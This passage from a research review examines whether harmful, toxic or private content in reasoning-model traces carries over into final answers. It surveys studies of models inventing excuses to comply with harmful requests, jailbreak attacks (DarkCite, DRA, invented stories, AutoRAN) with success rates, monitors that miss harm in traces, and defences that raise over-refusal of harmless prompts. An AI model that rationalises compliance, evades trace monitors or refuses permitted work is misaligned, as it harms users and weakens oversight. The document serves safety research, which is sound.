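| Both | Response complexity | Length and average sentence length |
| Both | Trajectory coherence | How closely the trend of risk in the trace matches the risk of the answer |
| Request and answer | Risk reduction | How far the answer lowers the risk in the request, according to Llama Guard 3 |

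In a comparison with human annotators, GPT-4o's labels for the passages matched theirs 89.43% of the time.

Risk density ranged from 1.85% of the trace for Qwen3-32B to 41.25% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model. Its rank correlation with the risk level of the answers was 0.92, so the models with the most harmful traces nearly always had the most harmful answers. Because this correlation compares whole models, it doesn't show that a given model's answers are worse after its worse traces. Poor training could make a model's traces and answers harmful independently.

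Trajectory coherence comes closest to measuring carry-over, but it is an odd measure of safety. Each passage gets a score, such as +1.0 for harmful content and −0.8 for a safe alternative, and later passages count for more. If *R* is the weighted sum and *L* is the risk level of the answer, then:

coherence = 1 − |*σ*(*R*) − *σ*(*L* − 1.5)|

Here *σ* is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a trace offers a safe alternative and then gives harmful content, so that *R* is 0.6. Coherence is then 0.83 if the answer is as harmful as possible and 0.54 if it is harmless. Gao and colleagues nevertheless count higher coherence as a sign of greater safety awareness, so a model that gave the harmless answer would score worse on this dimension.

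They also compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest and largest models but safer in the mid-sized ones. An average over all sizes could therefore hide these opposite effects.

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns one of sixteen labels to each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning traces. Ten labels are harmful, including suppressing a refusal, inventing a good motive for the user and supplying dangerous knowledge. Three are protective, such as citing a relevant rule, and three are neutral.

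The researchers kept only traces that earlier annotators had considered wholly or partly harmful, yet 31% of the sentences were protective or neutral. Because this selection left no clean traces for comparison, the data can't provide a carry-over rate.

The right label for a sentence often depends on what comes later. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is a genuine warning only if the model goes on to refuse rather than help. This is one reason automatic monitors struggle with reasoning traces. Methods that read a model's internal activations scored between about 0.70 and 0.85 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones. With all sixteen labels, they scored between 0.25 and 0.50. The best general-purpose language model reached 0.56, and a small model the researchers trained for the task reached 0.64.

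People found the labels easier. Two groups of four annotators had agreement scores of 0.74 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they labelled only 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their examples to label the full dataset.

In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, none of the five sentences before it contained a warning, an excuse or any other sign of what was coming. A monitor that relies on such signs would often react too late.

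### Amount, sensitivity and length

Leakage from reasoning is a privacy problem when a model's trace contains personal details that its final answer withholds. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to announce an employee's promotion without revealing the employee's name, staff number or email address. The model repeated all three in its trace while working out what to remove, then wrote an announcement with "[Name]" in place of the name.

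Recording only whether a trace contains personal data does not distinguish one mention from fifty. A token share, like the risk density in SafeRBench, measures the amount. A weighted count also accounts for how sensitive each item is. If a name has a weight of 1 and a medical diagnosis a weight of 5, a trace that mentions the diagnosis once scores higher than one that repeats the name four times. Weighting could also make a threat count for more than a mild insult.

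Choosing the weights is a matter of judgement. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by sorting their tasks into three levels of severity and reporting each level separately. Without reasoning, six models disclosed the private conclusion in 87.9% of the most critical cases, about the same as their overall rate of 88.6%, so the high average doesn't come from trivial disclosures.

A longer trace is more likely to contain at least one leak. In HarmThoughts, traces average about 39 sentences for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 80 for OpenThinker-7B. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing a leak, a 39-sentence trace would have a 32% chance of containing at least one and an 80-sentence trace would have a 55% chance, even though both models leaked equally often per sentence. Length can have the opposite effect on a token share, because padding a trace with harmless text lowers the share without removing any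 leaked content.

This may help explain two findings that seem to conflict. Qiao and colleagues cite Green and colleagues as showing that longer traces can leak more personal data. In SafeRBench, by contrast, models with longer and denser responses had a lower risk density. Plotting leakage against length would show whether a model leaks more often per sentence or just writes more sentences.

### When reasoning protects the answer but not the data

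In his November 2026 audit, Otroshi Shahreza tested whether instructions alone can keep records confidential. Each system prompt contained invented records for three people and an instruction to disclose personal data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user then tried to obtain someone else's data, for example by giving a wrong identity number and asking the model to correct it.

For Qwen3 8B, switching on reasoning reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42% of outputs, but total exposure, which counts leaks in either the trace or the answer, was 65%. So 23% of outputs leaked only in the trace. The carry-over rate, the share of outputs with a trace leak that also leaked in the answer, was therefore at most 65% (42/65).

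Other models behaved differently. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, leaked more in its answers with reasoning on (79%, up from 69%), and its total exposure was 87%. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in an answer but had a total exposure of 50%. Gemma 4 31B had a total exposure of only 3%, so reasoning doesn't inevitably expose confidential data.

The audit also tested whether content that stayed in a trace could appear in a later answer. The researcher kept the first trace in the conversation, removed the other person's record and asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. An ordinary carry-over rate would exclude these cases because it covers only the first answer.

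An answer can also leak information without containing any forbidden text. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. A refusal was therefore evidence of a diagnosis, though a search for names and numbers would not have flagged it. A toxicity classifier could similarly miss sarcasm and implied contempt.

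### Applying the measures to toxicity

None of these studies measures abusive language in both the trace and the answer. Xu and colleagues report a "toxicity score", but their judge rates harmfulness. The twenty principles in *Chain of Risk* are closer to a measure of abusive language, since they include discrimination and psychological harm, but a crude insult that involves neither might score low on all of them. Kini and colleagues measure toxicity itself in reasoning models, but only in the final answers.

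| Measure | Used so far for | What a toxicity version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Four-cell table | Privacy, harmfulness | The same toxicity test for the trace and the answer |
| Severity gap | Harmfulness | Toxicity scores that don't rise with length |
| Token share | Harmfulness | Labels for each abusive passage |
| Sentence labels | Harmful compliance | Separate labels for using abuse and quoting it |
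| Total exposure | Privacy | A decision about who can read the trace |
| Mean toxicity | Toxicity of final answers | Scores for traces as well |

Using the same classifier for both texts can make reasoning traces seem far more toxic than answers, even if both are clean. To fit Perspective's 501-character limit, researchers would have to split a 10,000-character trace into about twenty pieces. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of clean pieces, and a trace counts as toxic when any piece is flagged, it would wrongly flag about 6% of clean traces but only 0.3% of clean short answers. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the share of flagged pieces, or by measuring the false-positive rate separately for traces and answers.

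General safety classifiers also have trouble with reasoning traces, because traces mix safe and unsafe passages and often mention harmful subjects for good reasons. Kakkar and colleagues report that in earlier tests, some classifiers lost as much as 20 points of F1, on a 100-point scale, when applied to traces.

Quoted words already mislead classifiers in answers, and they are likely to be a bigger problem in traces, because a self-check that works perfectly may still list the words it checks for. Suppose a model quotes an abusive word in 30% of its traces and repeats it in the answer in 1% of those cases. Trace-only exposure would be almost 30%, but the carry-over rate would be 1%.

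In the November 2026 audit, two language models that checked the results found more leaks in the reasoning than the automatic search did, because they counted details the user had already given in the question, such as a diagnosis. The search was designed to exclude these. Either approach is acceptable, but a study should apply the same one to both the trace and the answer. For toxicity, it would help to sort traces into those that use abuse, those that only quote it and those that contain none. Researchers could then calculate a carry-over rate for quoted abuse, which is the kind that matters in the parcel case.

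Some traces aren't available to score. Qiao and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of their comparison because it provided no trace. If a provider supplies a summary of the reasoning, the scores will measure only the summary. In the parcel case, a summary might read "I checked the draft for insults", without the word "idiot". The trace would then count as clean and the customer's reply as answer-only harm, although the insult had carried over from the reasoning. A summary could also hide trace-only exposure.

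To measure total exposure, researchers should score whatever text users or staff can read, even if it is a summary. Measuring carry-over requires the raw trace. Even the raw trace has limits, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect the computation that produced its answer.

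## Whether toxic reasoning causes toxic answers

In the parcel case, the word "idiot" appeared in the support assistant's reasoning trace and then in its reply. The trace could have contributed to this in at least four ways:

- Copying: the word is now in the model's context, so the model is more likely to write it again.
- Commitment: the trace starts by treating the customer as unreasonable, and everything after that, including the reply, continues in the same vein.
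- Excuse: the model writes a reason why rudeness would be acceptable, such as that the customer is joking, and then acts on it.
- A blurred boundary: the model carries on reasoning after the reply has begun, so the customer sees the list of insults.

A toxic trace and a toxic reply may instead have a common cause. An abusive message from the customer could make both rude, in which case deleting the insult from the trace wouldn't change the reply. Training may also make a model ruder in general. Carry-over rates can't show whether the trace caused the reply's toxicity or both had a common cause. Experiments that change the reasoning while keeping the prompt the same can test this, but nearly all of those so far concern harmful requests, privacy or mathematics.

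### Early evidence from "think step by step"

The oldest evidence predates reasoning models. In 2022, researchers could get a model to reason by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tested how this affected three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One of their tests, HarmfulQ, contains 200 questions such as how to bully someone. They collected five outputs per question and labelled by hand whether each encouraged or discouraged the harmful behaviour. They call the discouraging outputs "non-toxic", but the labels measure harmfulness.

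| Model | Discouraged harm: direct answer | Discouraged harm: step by step |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% |

The average fall was 19.4 percentage points, and text-davinci-003 accounts for over 90% of it. The two older versions already encouraged harm about 80% of the time, so their results could not get much worse.

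HarmfulQ can't show that a harmful trace caused a harmful answer, because the researchers labelled the step-by-step text itself and there was no separate answer. "Step by step" is also a natural way to ask for instructions, so the phrase may simply have made the request more explicit.

Their three tests of stereotyping did have an answer separate from the reasoning. The model wrote its reasoning, and the researchers then fed that reasoning back and asked for a final choice. One question describes a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families and asks who has more than one wife. The model correctly chose "Not enough info" when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. It seems to have stuck to a bad argument once it had written one.

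Across the three stereotype tests and three models, the share of unbiased answers fell by 8.8 points on average. But it rose by about two points for text-davinci-003, the same model that did much worse on harmful questions. Neither the stereotype tests nor the harmful questions measured abusive language.

### Models that excuse harmful requests

Newer reasoning models provide better evidence about excuses. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach studied nine models trained in mathematics, code or similar subjects. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject before this training and 60% to 95% afterwards.

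Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one sentence that excused the request. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model's trace suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and the model then provided a plan. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace also described the request as harmful or illegal, so the models could still recognise harm.

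To find out what the excuses did, Yong and Bach built two measures of a model's internal state, one for compliance and one for perceived harm:

1. They wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts for each measure. For compliance, one prompt in a pair told the model to help and the other told it to refuse. For perceived harm, one told it to call a question unsafe and the other to call it safe.
2. They combined these prompts with 100 questions that touch on safety, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).
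3. They compared the model's internal activations under the opposing prompts, which gave them a direction for each measure.
4. They checked how far the activations moved along each direction during each sentence of a trace.

The score at each layer of the model is:

score = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ / ‖*V*‖

Here *h* is the activation at the end of a sentence, *v* is the direction at that layer, and *V* joins the directions from all layers into one long vector. A higher score means the activation points more strongly along the direction.

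They then ran a causal test on 102 excuses written by the model s1.1-7B. For each one, they had the model rewrite the sentence until it was no longer an excuse, keeping everything before it the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The prompt and the earlier reasoning were identical, so the excuse itself must have caused the difference. However, the table covers only the model's internal state and doesn't show how often the final answer changed.

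Another experiment tested whether that state affects the answer. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often. In one case, it had been willing to write a guide to setting up a white supremacist website because it assumed the user was curious or writing a story, but it refused once perceived harm was raised. Excuses therefore probably cause some harmful answers, although nobody has measured how many.

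Excuses in the reasoning trace can't fully explain the harmful answers, because even in the worst-affected model, at least 40% of those answers followed a trace without an excuse. Excuses may also matter less for toxicity, since a customer asking about a parcel hasn't requested an insult and there is no harmful request to excuse.

### What reasoning changes inside a model

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so differences in training could not explain the results. GPT-4.1 scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

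| Model | Harmful answers: reasoning off | Harmful answers: reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% |

They also changed how the models reasoned by starting the trace with a non-toxic sentence. Some of these sentences committed the model to a lazy approach, such as looking for simple confirmation without re-examining the logic, and others told it to avoid such approaches. Across eight models, the rate of harmful answers was about 10% higher on average with the first kind of sentence than with the second.

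Their explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each new word draws on earlier ones. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B's prompt still contains an empty space where the trace would go. Some heads focus on this space as the model starts its answer, and disabling them weakened the internal signs of refusal more than disabling random heads did. With reasoning on, those heads focus elsewhere. This suggests that a trace can weaken refusal whatever it contains. An experiment on toxic reasoning therefore needs to compare toxic traces with clean ones, because comparing them with no trace would mix the effect of toxic content with the effect of having a trace at all.

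Yan and colleagues also found evidence that training is a common cause. Fine-tuning eight models on the GSM8K mathematics problems raised their rates of harmful answers by about five percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on the same problems had almost no effect when the task was changed to copying text. When they switched off the neurons most closely associated with refusal, harmful answers rose by 13 points and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18. Switching off random neurons made answers slightly safer and lowered accuracy by only 7 points. Safety and mathematics seem to share some neurons, so training one can damage the other.

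To measure this competition, they combined two changes in the neurons during training:

RAS = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

*RAS* stands for reciprocal activation shift, *a* is the average loss of activation on harmful requests, and *b* is the average gain on mathematics. RAS is high only when both *a* and *b* are high. Across four models, its correlation with the rise in harmful answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.89 and averaged 0.65. These are rough estimates because each correlation is based on only a few checkpoints.

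The same distinction matters for the clearest result on toxicity itself, Kini and colleagues' finding that models trained on reasoning traces scored much higher. They scored only the final answers, so the traces the models wrote while answering might have caused all of the increase or none of it. They also found that models that drifted further from their originals often lost more of their good behaviour, as would be expected if training caused both the drift and the loss.

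### Carrying on with a bad line of thought

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when their reasoning goes wrong and correct themselves, using questions in mathematics, science and coding. They first showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill models a piece of bad reasoning and asked whether it was helpful. The largest models were nearly perfect at spotting reasoning about a completely different question.

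The researchers then put the same text at the start of the model's own trace and let it continue. For example, the trace for a polynomial problem might begin with a passage about photosynthesis. Every type of bad reasoning lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original value. With short irrelevant passages, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest, although larger models were better at recognising the bad reasoning when asked.

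Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short passages. The model continued the irrelevant line of thought in 28 of them. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29, but only to check details within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the bad reasoning helped somewhat. Accuracy still reached no more than about half its normal level when the bad reasoning was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about a slightly different question.

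This is good evidence for commitment. It also suggests that self-checks can fail, because a model that can identify an insult in someone else's text may not react to one in its own trace. But the researchers chose the inserted text, and a model might rarely write anything like it unprompted. A model can also correct the trace in its answer. In 9 of 30 successful cases, the model recovered only when it wrote its response.

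### The case that visible reasoning changes little

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) make the best case that what a model will do is largely determined before it writes any reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful and harmless prompts, and used four safety classifiers to label each final answer as a refusal or not. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict that label from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

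The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen case that ends in refusal than to one that ends in compliance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the first word did little better than chance, so the information that predicted refusal was in the model's internal state.

To see when the decision became fixed, they cut traces short:

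1. They sampled eight traces for each prompt.
2. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. From each cut trace, they sampled eight final answers.
4. They calculated the share of those answers that were refusals, *q*, and then 4*q*(1 − *q*). This is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly.

If each answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. The measured average was below 0.2 for all four models, even when only 20% of the trace remained. The value is 0.44 when one answer out of eight differs from the rest, so more than half of these shortened traces must have produced eight matching answers.

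Agreement at 20% doesn't quite prove that later reasoning has no effect. All eight answers could refuse at that point and comply after the full trace, and the measure would be zero both times. Ri and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without reasoning helps here. They sampled 32 of each per prompt, and the majority decision was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

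The researchers also tested whether an apparent reversal within a trace affects the answer. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing from text that favours refusal to text that favours compliance, or the reverse. They cut the trace just before and just after each swing and sampled 100 answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of swings made no significant difference to the answers. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way.

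Existing defences mostly made the models refuse more, without making them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Progressive Self-Reflection, the checkpoint method from Phan and colleagues, cut Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 38.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 43.5%. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. Lee and colleagues had found very few such refusals when they used ThinkSafe on the same model, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. One exception was a method called STAR-1, which made GPT-OSS-20B refuse fewer prompts of both kinds.

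Privacy research provides separate evidence that bad answers aren't simply a result of bad traces. Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for longer, increasing the trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The traces used private data more often, by about 12 percentage points, but the answers also kept it private more often, by about 10 points. If leaks in the trace were the main cause of leaks in the answer, the answers should have become less private.

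They also read 100 answers that leaked personal data and labeled the causes. The most common cause, with 39.8% of the labels, was that the model misunderstood what was appropriate in the situation. Only 9.4% of the labels were for reasoning that had spilled into the answer. In a separate count, reasoning appeared in 5.55% of all final answers on average and in 26.4% of those from the worst model, s1. Reasoning that spills into answers is therefore a real but limited problem, and it is much more serious in some models than in others.

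In their most direct test, they let each model finish reasoning, replaced any personal data in the trace with placeholders such as "<name>", and then let it answer. This removed roughly a fifth to a third of the leaks from the answers in five of the eight models and made no difference in the other three. Two of those three, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, consistently took personal data from the prompt instead of the trace, so editing the trace couldn't prevent those leaks.

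Even the reductions may not measure how much the models had been copying. Green and colleagues suspect that the placeholders made the models more cautious in general, and most of the models also shared less of the information they were supposed to share. In the parcel case, the customer's message didn't contain the insult, so deleting the insult from the trace would leave the model no text to copy it from. The privacy result may therefore understate how much editing the trace could help with toxicity.

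### How far the two sides conflict

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that seems to support both sides. Some studies conclude that unsafe thoughts are the main cause of unsafe answers. Others find only a weak causal link between whether a reasoning trace is valid and whether the answer is correct, because models often reach correct answers after invalid reasoning. Both findings can be true, since an answer may not depend on a faulty calculation step but may still depend on whether the model decides in its trace to comply with a harmful request.

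In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) show how an early decision can still depend on the text of the trace. They sampled five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers for each trace, and scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If every answer after one trace scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, the scores vary widely across the prompt's answers but not at all within either trace. In all four models, scores varied much less among answers that shared a trace than among all the answers to a prompt.

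This is strong evidence of causation because these models compute each new word only from the prompt and the text so far. If the prompt stays the same and different traces reliably lead to different answers, the text of the traces must be causing the difference.

The part of the reasoning that most affects the answer can come very early and look harmless. For one request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues started DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning with different sentences and sampled 15 answers for each. The average score was 0.98 when the model began by saying it was trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, but 0 when it began by saying that someone was asking how to commit it. The two openings had similar effects on another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers chose prompts for which the reasoning made a large difference, so most prompts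 won't be this sensitive.

These results fit well with those of Ri and colleagues. The first 20% of a trace includes the opening sentence, so a decision fixed by that point could still depend on how the trace began. The probe can't show whether it does. If two traces share a prompt and first word, the model's internal state at that word is identical, so the probe must make the same prediction for both. Its high AUROC shows that some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to refusal, but it can't explain why the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes doesn't.

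SafePath, one of the defences Ri and colleagues tested, also shows that text in the trace can affect a model's answers. It puts a short statement about safety at the start of the reasoning. This cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 68.2%, and Olmo's from 70.6% to 30.7%. It also increased over-refusal, so it didn't improve the models' judgement. The evidence suggests that the start of a trace can strongly influence whether a model complies, while most of what follows has little further effect.

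Much less of this applies to toxicity. Refusal is a single decision that a model can make at the start, but an insult can appear at any word. In the parcel case, the model was always going to help the customer, and knowing that it decided this early wouldn't reveal whether it would write "idiot" three sentences later. Refusal and toxicity can also rise together. In Kini and colleagues' tests, the models trained on traces refused 82.73% of short questions about ethics under ordinary instructions, compared with 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models, and their toxicity scores more than doubled.

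There is good evidence that reasoning can cause harmful compliance, mainly through commitment and excuses. Toxic answers seem more likely to come from copying the trace, but the closest evidence is about leaks of personal data, and editing the trace removed at most about a third of those. A trace could also cause a toxic answer without containing any toxic words, just as the opening sentences about identity theft changed the answer without giving any instructions.

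### An experiment that would settle it for toxicity

None of these studies removed abusive language from a trace and measured the toxicity of the answer. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. Give a clean model ordinary prompts with an instruction to check for abuse, and keep the traces that contain abusive words.
2. Make several copies of each trace, each with a different edit.
3. End every copy at the same point and have the model write a final answer from it.
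4. Score all the answers with the same classifier, and have people who don't know which edit was used check the ones it flags.

Each explanation predicts that a different edit will make the answers cleaner:

| Explanation | Edit that should reduce toxicity |
|---|---|
| Copying | Replace each abusive word with a description, such as "a common insult" |
| Commitment | Rewrite the hostile argument, but keep the abusive words |
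| Excuse | Rewrite only the sentence that excuses rudeness |
| Presence of a trace | Delete all the reasoning |
| Common cause | None of these |

Answers that resume the reasoning after the trace ends need a different check. Raters could mark these answers, and the researchers could analyse them separately.

Another copy should have a harmless word or sentence rewritten, to check whether any edit makes the model more careful, as the placeholders may have done. For the larger rewrites, the model should write the new text, as in the test of excuses, so that it doesn't have to continue from something it would never have written. The researchers should also add abusive words to clean traces. If copying is the cause, adding the words should make answers more toxic and removing them should make answers less toxic.

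The prompts should include some with abuse and some without, with separate results for each. A model might repeat an insult from the customer's message whatever happens to the trace, just as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 took personal data from the prompt.

If 1% of answers repeated an abusive word from the original traces and 0.1% contained one after the edit, the experiment would need about 1,050 answers per version, each from a different trace, to detect the difference. If only one trace in three contained an abusive word, the researchers would need to generate about 3,200 traces to find enough.

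## How leakage can be prevented, and at what cost

Developers can try to prevent toxic reasoning and toxic answers without knowing why the first leads to the second. They can screen requests before the model reasons, train it to reason differently, adjust its internal state as it works, or filter what it has written. Nearly all the tests of these methods measure compliance with harmful requests, and one measures leaks of personal data. The methods can make a model refuse harmless requests, reduce its accuracy, require extra computation, and spoil a clean model's good answers.

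### Before reasoning: checking only when there is a risk

The simplest way to protect clean drafts is to avoid running the self-check on them. A separate detector can read each draft first, so that the self-check runs only on drafts the detector flags. Without a detector, the self-check that repairs 80% of toxic drafts and spoils 1% of clean ones raised a model's toxicity from 0.5% to 1.1%. If the detector flags 90% of toxic drafts and 5% of clean ones, the overall repair rate falls to 72%, but the spoil rate falls to 0.05%. Toxicity then drops from 0.5% to about 0.19%, and the self-check would increase toxicity only in a model that started below about 0.07%. This assumes that flagged clean drafts are no easier to spoil than others, which may be optimistic.

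A detector could also read the request instead of the draft. In the parcel case, it would not flag a complaint about a late delivery, so the model would never write its list of insults. But it would miss the rare toxic reply to a harmless request.

Safety Context Injection, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, puts a separate model in front of the one it protects:

1. A small guard model reads the request and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe.
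2. If the label is "unsafe", the system sends a refusal and the protected model never sees the request.
3. Otherwise, the system places a short report with the label and any risk categories before the request, and the protected model answers.

A second version replaces the guard with an agent that can extract names, search for known jailbreak patterns and run other classifiers before it writes a longer report. The table shows how often five kinds of attack using requests from AdvBench succeeded against Qwen3-Thinking. The last two columns use different models as the agent.

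| Attack | No defence | Guard | Agent: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent: GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCite (citations as false authority) | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| DRA (disguised request) | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Invented story, one turn | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Invented story, several turns | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| AutoRAN (targets safety reasoning) | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

The agent usually did better than the guard, but its reports were much longer. The guard's reports averaged about 28 tokens, and the agent's averaged 185 to 322, depending on the model and the test. Those figures exclude anything the agent wrote while investigating.

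The system adds a report even to requests that the guard classifies as safe, so it is less selective than the defence described above. A mistaken report can also lead the protected model to treat a harmful request as safe. In one example, a request about identity theft was presented as part of an educational project. The guard reported no risk, and the protected model's response praised the project as ethically sound. Adding a report only to controversial requests would avoid false reports of safety and leave most ordinary requests unchanged.

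Xu and colleagues tested only attacks, so the defences' effect on harmless requests is unknown. The defences narrowed the gap between the trace and the answer in all 24 comparisons, but only one comparison had a *p*-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

### In training: a few safety examples

Training adds no computation when the model answers, and it can require little data. The model s1.1-7B learned to reason from 1,000 examples in science, mathematics and similar subjects. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach retrained it with 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety mixed in, taken from an existing dataset, STAR-1. Attack success on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy in science or mathematics. The same method cut a Llama model's attack success rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

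More elaborate jailbreaks, from a collection called WildJailbreak, still succeeded against the retrained Llama model 24.6% of the time. Training on the full STAR-1 dataset, which is twenty times larger, only lowered this to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that the training examples need to include adversarial prompts, since STAR-1's harmful requests are straightforward.

The traces improved less than the answers. In about 37% of the retrained s1.1-7B's safe outputs, the model still made excuses for the request in its trace. The training made it less likely to act on such excuses but didn't stop it from writing them. An excuse isn't necessarily harmful content, so 37% isn't the rate at which harmful content appeared only in the trace. But a shop whose assistant was trained this way might still find arguments for being rude to customers in its logs, even when the replies were polite.

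### In training: repairing the faulty step

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tried to correct the reasoning itself. They found that in 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, the model had first identified the risk in its reasoning trace. In 57% of those cases, it then reasoned that adding a warning would make answering acceptable. Excluding those cases leaves about 40% of the unsafe answers, which is consistent with the 20% to 60% that Yong and Bach attributed to excuses.

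Their method, Chain-of-Guardrail, works as follows:

1. The model responds to a harmful prompt, and the researchers divide its trace into three parts: noticing the risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond.
2. A classifier identifies how the model talked itself into complying.
3. The same model repairs the trace. In the "recomposition" version, it rewrites the analysis and the decision. In the "backtrack" version, it keeps them and adds a self-check at the end.
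4. The model writes a new answer from the repaired trace, and the researchers train it on the result.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B over five tests with harmful prompts and four tests of reasoning and coding. STAR-1 and SafeKey are rival training methods.

| Training | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
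| Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6% |
| Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9% |

Both versions were about as safe as the best rival or safer, and they lost far less accuracy.

The backtrack version has to show the model its own bad reasoning without training it to reason that way. Mao and colleagues did this by calculating the training loss only on the self-check and the answer. When they included the bad reasoning in the loss, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 22.4%, compared with 8.0% when they left it out. Developers could take the same precaution with self-written safety examples that quote abuse, so that the insult is included as context but the model isn't trained to write it.

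Mao and colleagues scored answers but not reasoning traces. A model trained to backtrack may well produce harmful reasoning before it corrects itself, which would turn carry-over into trace-only exposure. Recomposition should leave cleaner traces than backtracking. All 15,000 training prompts were harmful, and the main tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, so the method could also have increased over-refusal without those tests showing it.

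### In training: recovering from the model's own mistakes

A fixed set of repaired traces goes out of date, because the model makes different mistakes as it learns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, therefore collect mistakes throughout training, using reinforcement learning:

1. A guard model checks each trace token by token as the model practises.
2. If the guard marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the text up to that point.
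3. The model later resumes from the stored text and tries to recover.
4. It earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful prompt, or for a safe answer to a harmless prompt that isn't a refusal. Otherwise, it earns 0.

The store has a fixed size and discards its oldest traces first, so the model practises on mistakes that it still makes.

The researchers trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B's results were:

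| Training | Harmful: WildJailbreak | Harmful: Fortress | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 51.1% | 1.2% | 60.0% |
| Same reinforcement learning, no stored traces | 17.2% | 37.3% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-ReSET | 4.9% | 22.8% | 3.6% | 62.3% |

Practising recovery clearly improved on the results of ordinary reinforcement learning. With it, this model refused harmless prompts slightly more often, though the two DeepSeek models refused fewer of them than before.

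Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an unsafe trace led to a safe answer. This recovery rate is 100% minus the carry-over rate, so it is the most direct evidence on carry-over from any of these methods. It was substantially higher after Self-ReSET than after the other reinforcement learning methods. But the two DeepSeek models did much worse when the researchers started them from traces in which the harm was hard to spot, recovering in 23.5% and 37% of cases, up from none before training.

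The model recovers after the unsafe text is already in the trace, so anyone who can read the trace may still see it. The method also needs a guard model to recognise unsafe reasoning, but only during training.

### During reasoning: steering by safety principle

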